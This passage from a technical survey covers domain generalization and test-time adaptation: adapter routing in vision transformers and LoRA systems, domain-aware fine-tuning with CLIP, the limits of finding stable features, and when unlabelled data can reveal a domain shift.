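A developer can also give each known domain its own adapter, as in the robot system described earlier, and add a *router* that decides which adapters to use for each input. In *Customizing Domain Adapters for Domain Generalization*, Ji, Huang and colleagues placed one adapter per training domain inside each block of an image transformer. Some adapters use convolutions, which suit textures and colours, and others use a design that suits outlines. The router learns to predict an image's domain and uses that prediction to weight its average of the adapters' outputs.

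On PACS, this method scored 89.4% in unseen styles, compared with 86.2% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same network. Most of the gain did not depend on domain-specific modules. The method scored 88.9% with two adapters of different designs and a router that was not trained to recognize domains. Adding a third adapter, so that there was one for each domain, did not improve the score. Training the router to recognize domains added the remaining 0.5 points. On DomainNet, training it this way added 0.7 points of the 3.0-point gain.

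For unseen styles, the router gave 92% of the weight for sketches to the cartoon adapter and 67% for art to the photograph adapter. It chooses among known domains by appearance, which works if domains that look alike share the same relation between input and label. If a new hospital's images resemble those of hospital A but its doctors grade like those of hospital B, the router will wrongly choose A's adapter. SFB instead estimates the relation in the new domain.

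Ji and colleagues also fine-tuned the shared part. Fine-tuning the whole network scored 1.2 points higher on PACS than training only the adapters and the classifier. They attribute the difference to the small size of the pretrained network.

Recent systems for language models do freeze it. In *AutoAdapt* (McGiff and colleagues, 2026), each domain gets a LoRA adapter on an unchanged base model. The system represents each instruction $x$ as a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, averages these over each domain's training instructions to get a centre $c_k$, and sends a new instruction to the domain

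$$\hat k=\arg\max_k\frac{\phi(x)\cdot c_k}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert c_k\rVert}$$

Adding a domain requires only one more adapter and one more centre. *SemiAdapt-Instruct* (2026), which uses the same design, notes that this preserves the performance of existing adapters by construction. The whole system may still perform worse, however. For example, a new centre for insurance law could attract questions about contracts that previously went to the right adapter.

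*Brainstacks* (2026) trained a router on the measured loss of different combinations of adapters, and the best combination often left out the adapter for the input's nominal domain. A single input can contain two domains, such as a mathematics problem followed by a reading question, so *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) routes each token separately. Its system also outperformed the original model on a sentiment dataset that neither the adapters nor the router had trained on, so some of what adapters learn carries over to unseen data.

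Developers who have explicit information about a domain still have to decide how a model should use it. In *Domain-Aware Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, Kaplan, Keuper and colleagues (2024) used CLIP to describe the weather and time of day in street scenes. They either added this description to the class names that guide a segmentation model or subtracted it from them. They trained the models on Cityscapes, which has mostly clear daytime scenes, and tested them on unseen scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night.

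| Fine-tuning | Cityscapes | Unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network frozen | 69.2 | 50.5 |
| Whole network, no description | 76.9 | 62.6 |
| Description added | 77.2 | 63.5 |
| Description subtracted | 76.1 | 65.0 |

Both versions did better than plain fine-tuning in bad weather. Choosing between them involves a small trade-off, since the version that subtracts the description scored 1.5 points higher than the other in bad weather but 1.1 points lower in familiar conditions.

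### Finding the stable part

Separation can remove the trade-off only if developers can find the stable part, and they usually have few domains to find it with. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove, for a linear model, that DARE finds the most robust predictor once the number of training domains reaches the number of independent directions in which the domains' average features vary. With fewer domains, DARE comes close if most of the variation lies in a few of those directions. If a type of variation never occurs in training, no method can learn how to handle it.

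ACTIR's results on PACS may be an example. It beat ordinary training when the unseen style was art, cartoons or photographs, but on sketches it scored 62.1%, compared with 65.4% for ordinary training. Jiang and Veitch suspect that the training styles were not diverse enough, because they all had colour, unlike sketches.

*GRIT* (2025) learns which features to ignore from pairs of inputs that differ only in something irrelevant to the label, such as the background. A few pairs of several types can be more useful than many pairs, which may repeat one variation and leave others uncovered. How well a feature predicts the label also doesn't show whether the model should ignore it. In *FiLoRA* (2026), spurious features alone separated the labels about as well as the relevant ones alone, and in several cases better.

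There may also be no stable feature to find. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) studies outcomes with a hidden cause. In its example, $Y=C_1+C_2+\text{noise}$, where $C_1$ is hidden and $X=C_1-C_2+\text{noise}$ carries information about it. $C_1$ could be a patient's unrecorded state and $X$ a laboratory value. If the average of $C_1$ shifts between hospitals, the relation of $Y$ to the observed variables shifts too, so none of them is stable.

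The method learns from the training domains when $X$ is trustworthy, then uses unlabelled data to decide whether to use $X$ in each new domain, rather than relying on one fixed set of inputs. In two applications it predicted better than any fixed set it was compared with, though the gain on census incomes was small.

### Noticing what has changed

Unlabelled data do not always show which change has happened. Suppose all the variables and noise terms in Zuo and Wang's example have variance 1 in training. The best prediction from both inputs in training is then $1.5\,C_2+0.5\,X$. The table gives the mean squared error of this prediction, and of using $C_2$ alone, after two changes.

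| Change in the new domain | Variance of $X$ | Error with $C_2$ only | Error with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 1.50 |
| Noise in $X$ rises to variance 4 | 6 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Hidden cause $C_1$ rises to variance 4 | 6 | 5 | 2.25 |

The developer should drop $X$ after one change and keep it after the other, but if everything is normally distributed, $C_2$ and $X$ have the same joint distribution in both cases. Zuo and Wang prove that no summary of unlabelled inputs is sufficient in such situations, so the developer needs labels, or knowledge about what could have changed, to decide.

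Even when the data reveal the change, the system has to check for it. SFB assumes that each batch comes from a single domain. If a batch mixes equal numbers of digits from domains where colour is right 90% and 10% of the time, colour appears useless, and the adapted model's accuracy falls back to 75%, although 90% was possible in each domain. The result is worse if a model adapted to the 90% domain is used on the 10% domain without adapting again, because it will be right on only 10% of images there. Its stable classifier is still intact, but the combined prediction no longer follows it.

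*DOME* (2026) trains an encoder to describe the domain of any new sample directly, to make domains easier to recognize. Even a simple method that raises the model's confidence reached state-of-the-art accuracy when given this description as an extra input. Like a router, such an encoder cannot help when the input doesn't reveal the domain, as with a single coloured digit.

### The first inputs from a new domain

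SFB adapted to the coloured digits in batches of 2,048 images. If the model has to classify a batch before adapting to it, it can use either the stable classifier or the rule from the previous domain. In a domain where colour is right 10% of the time, the stable classifier would misclassify about 300 more images per batch than the best rule. A previous rule that follows colour will score 90% if nothing has changed and 10% if the relation has reversed. If those are the only two possibilities, following colour has a higher expected accuracy than the stable classifier only when the developer is more than 81% sure that nothing has changed.

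The developer faces the same choice between fit and robustness for these images. CoDAG keeps two models, but the developer must still choose which one to use. A hospital that analyses an archive can avoid the choice by collecting a batch of images and adapting the model to it before making any predictions.
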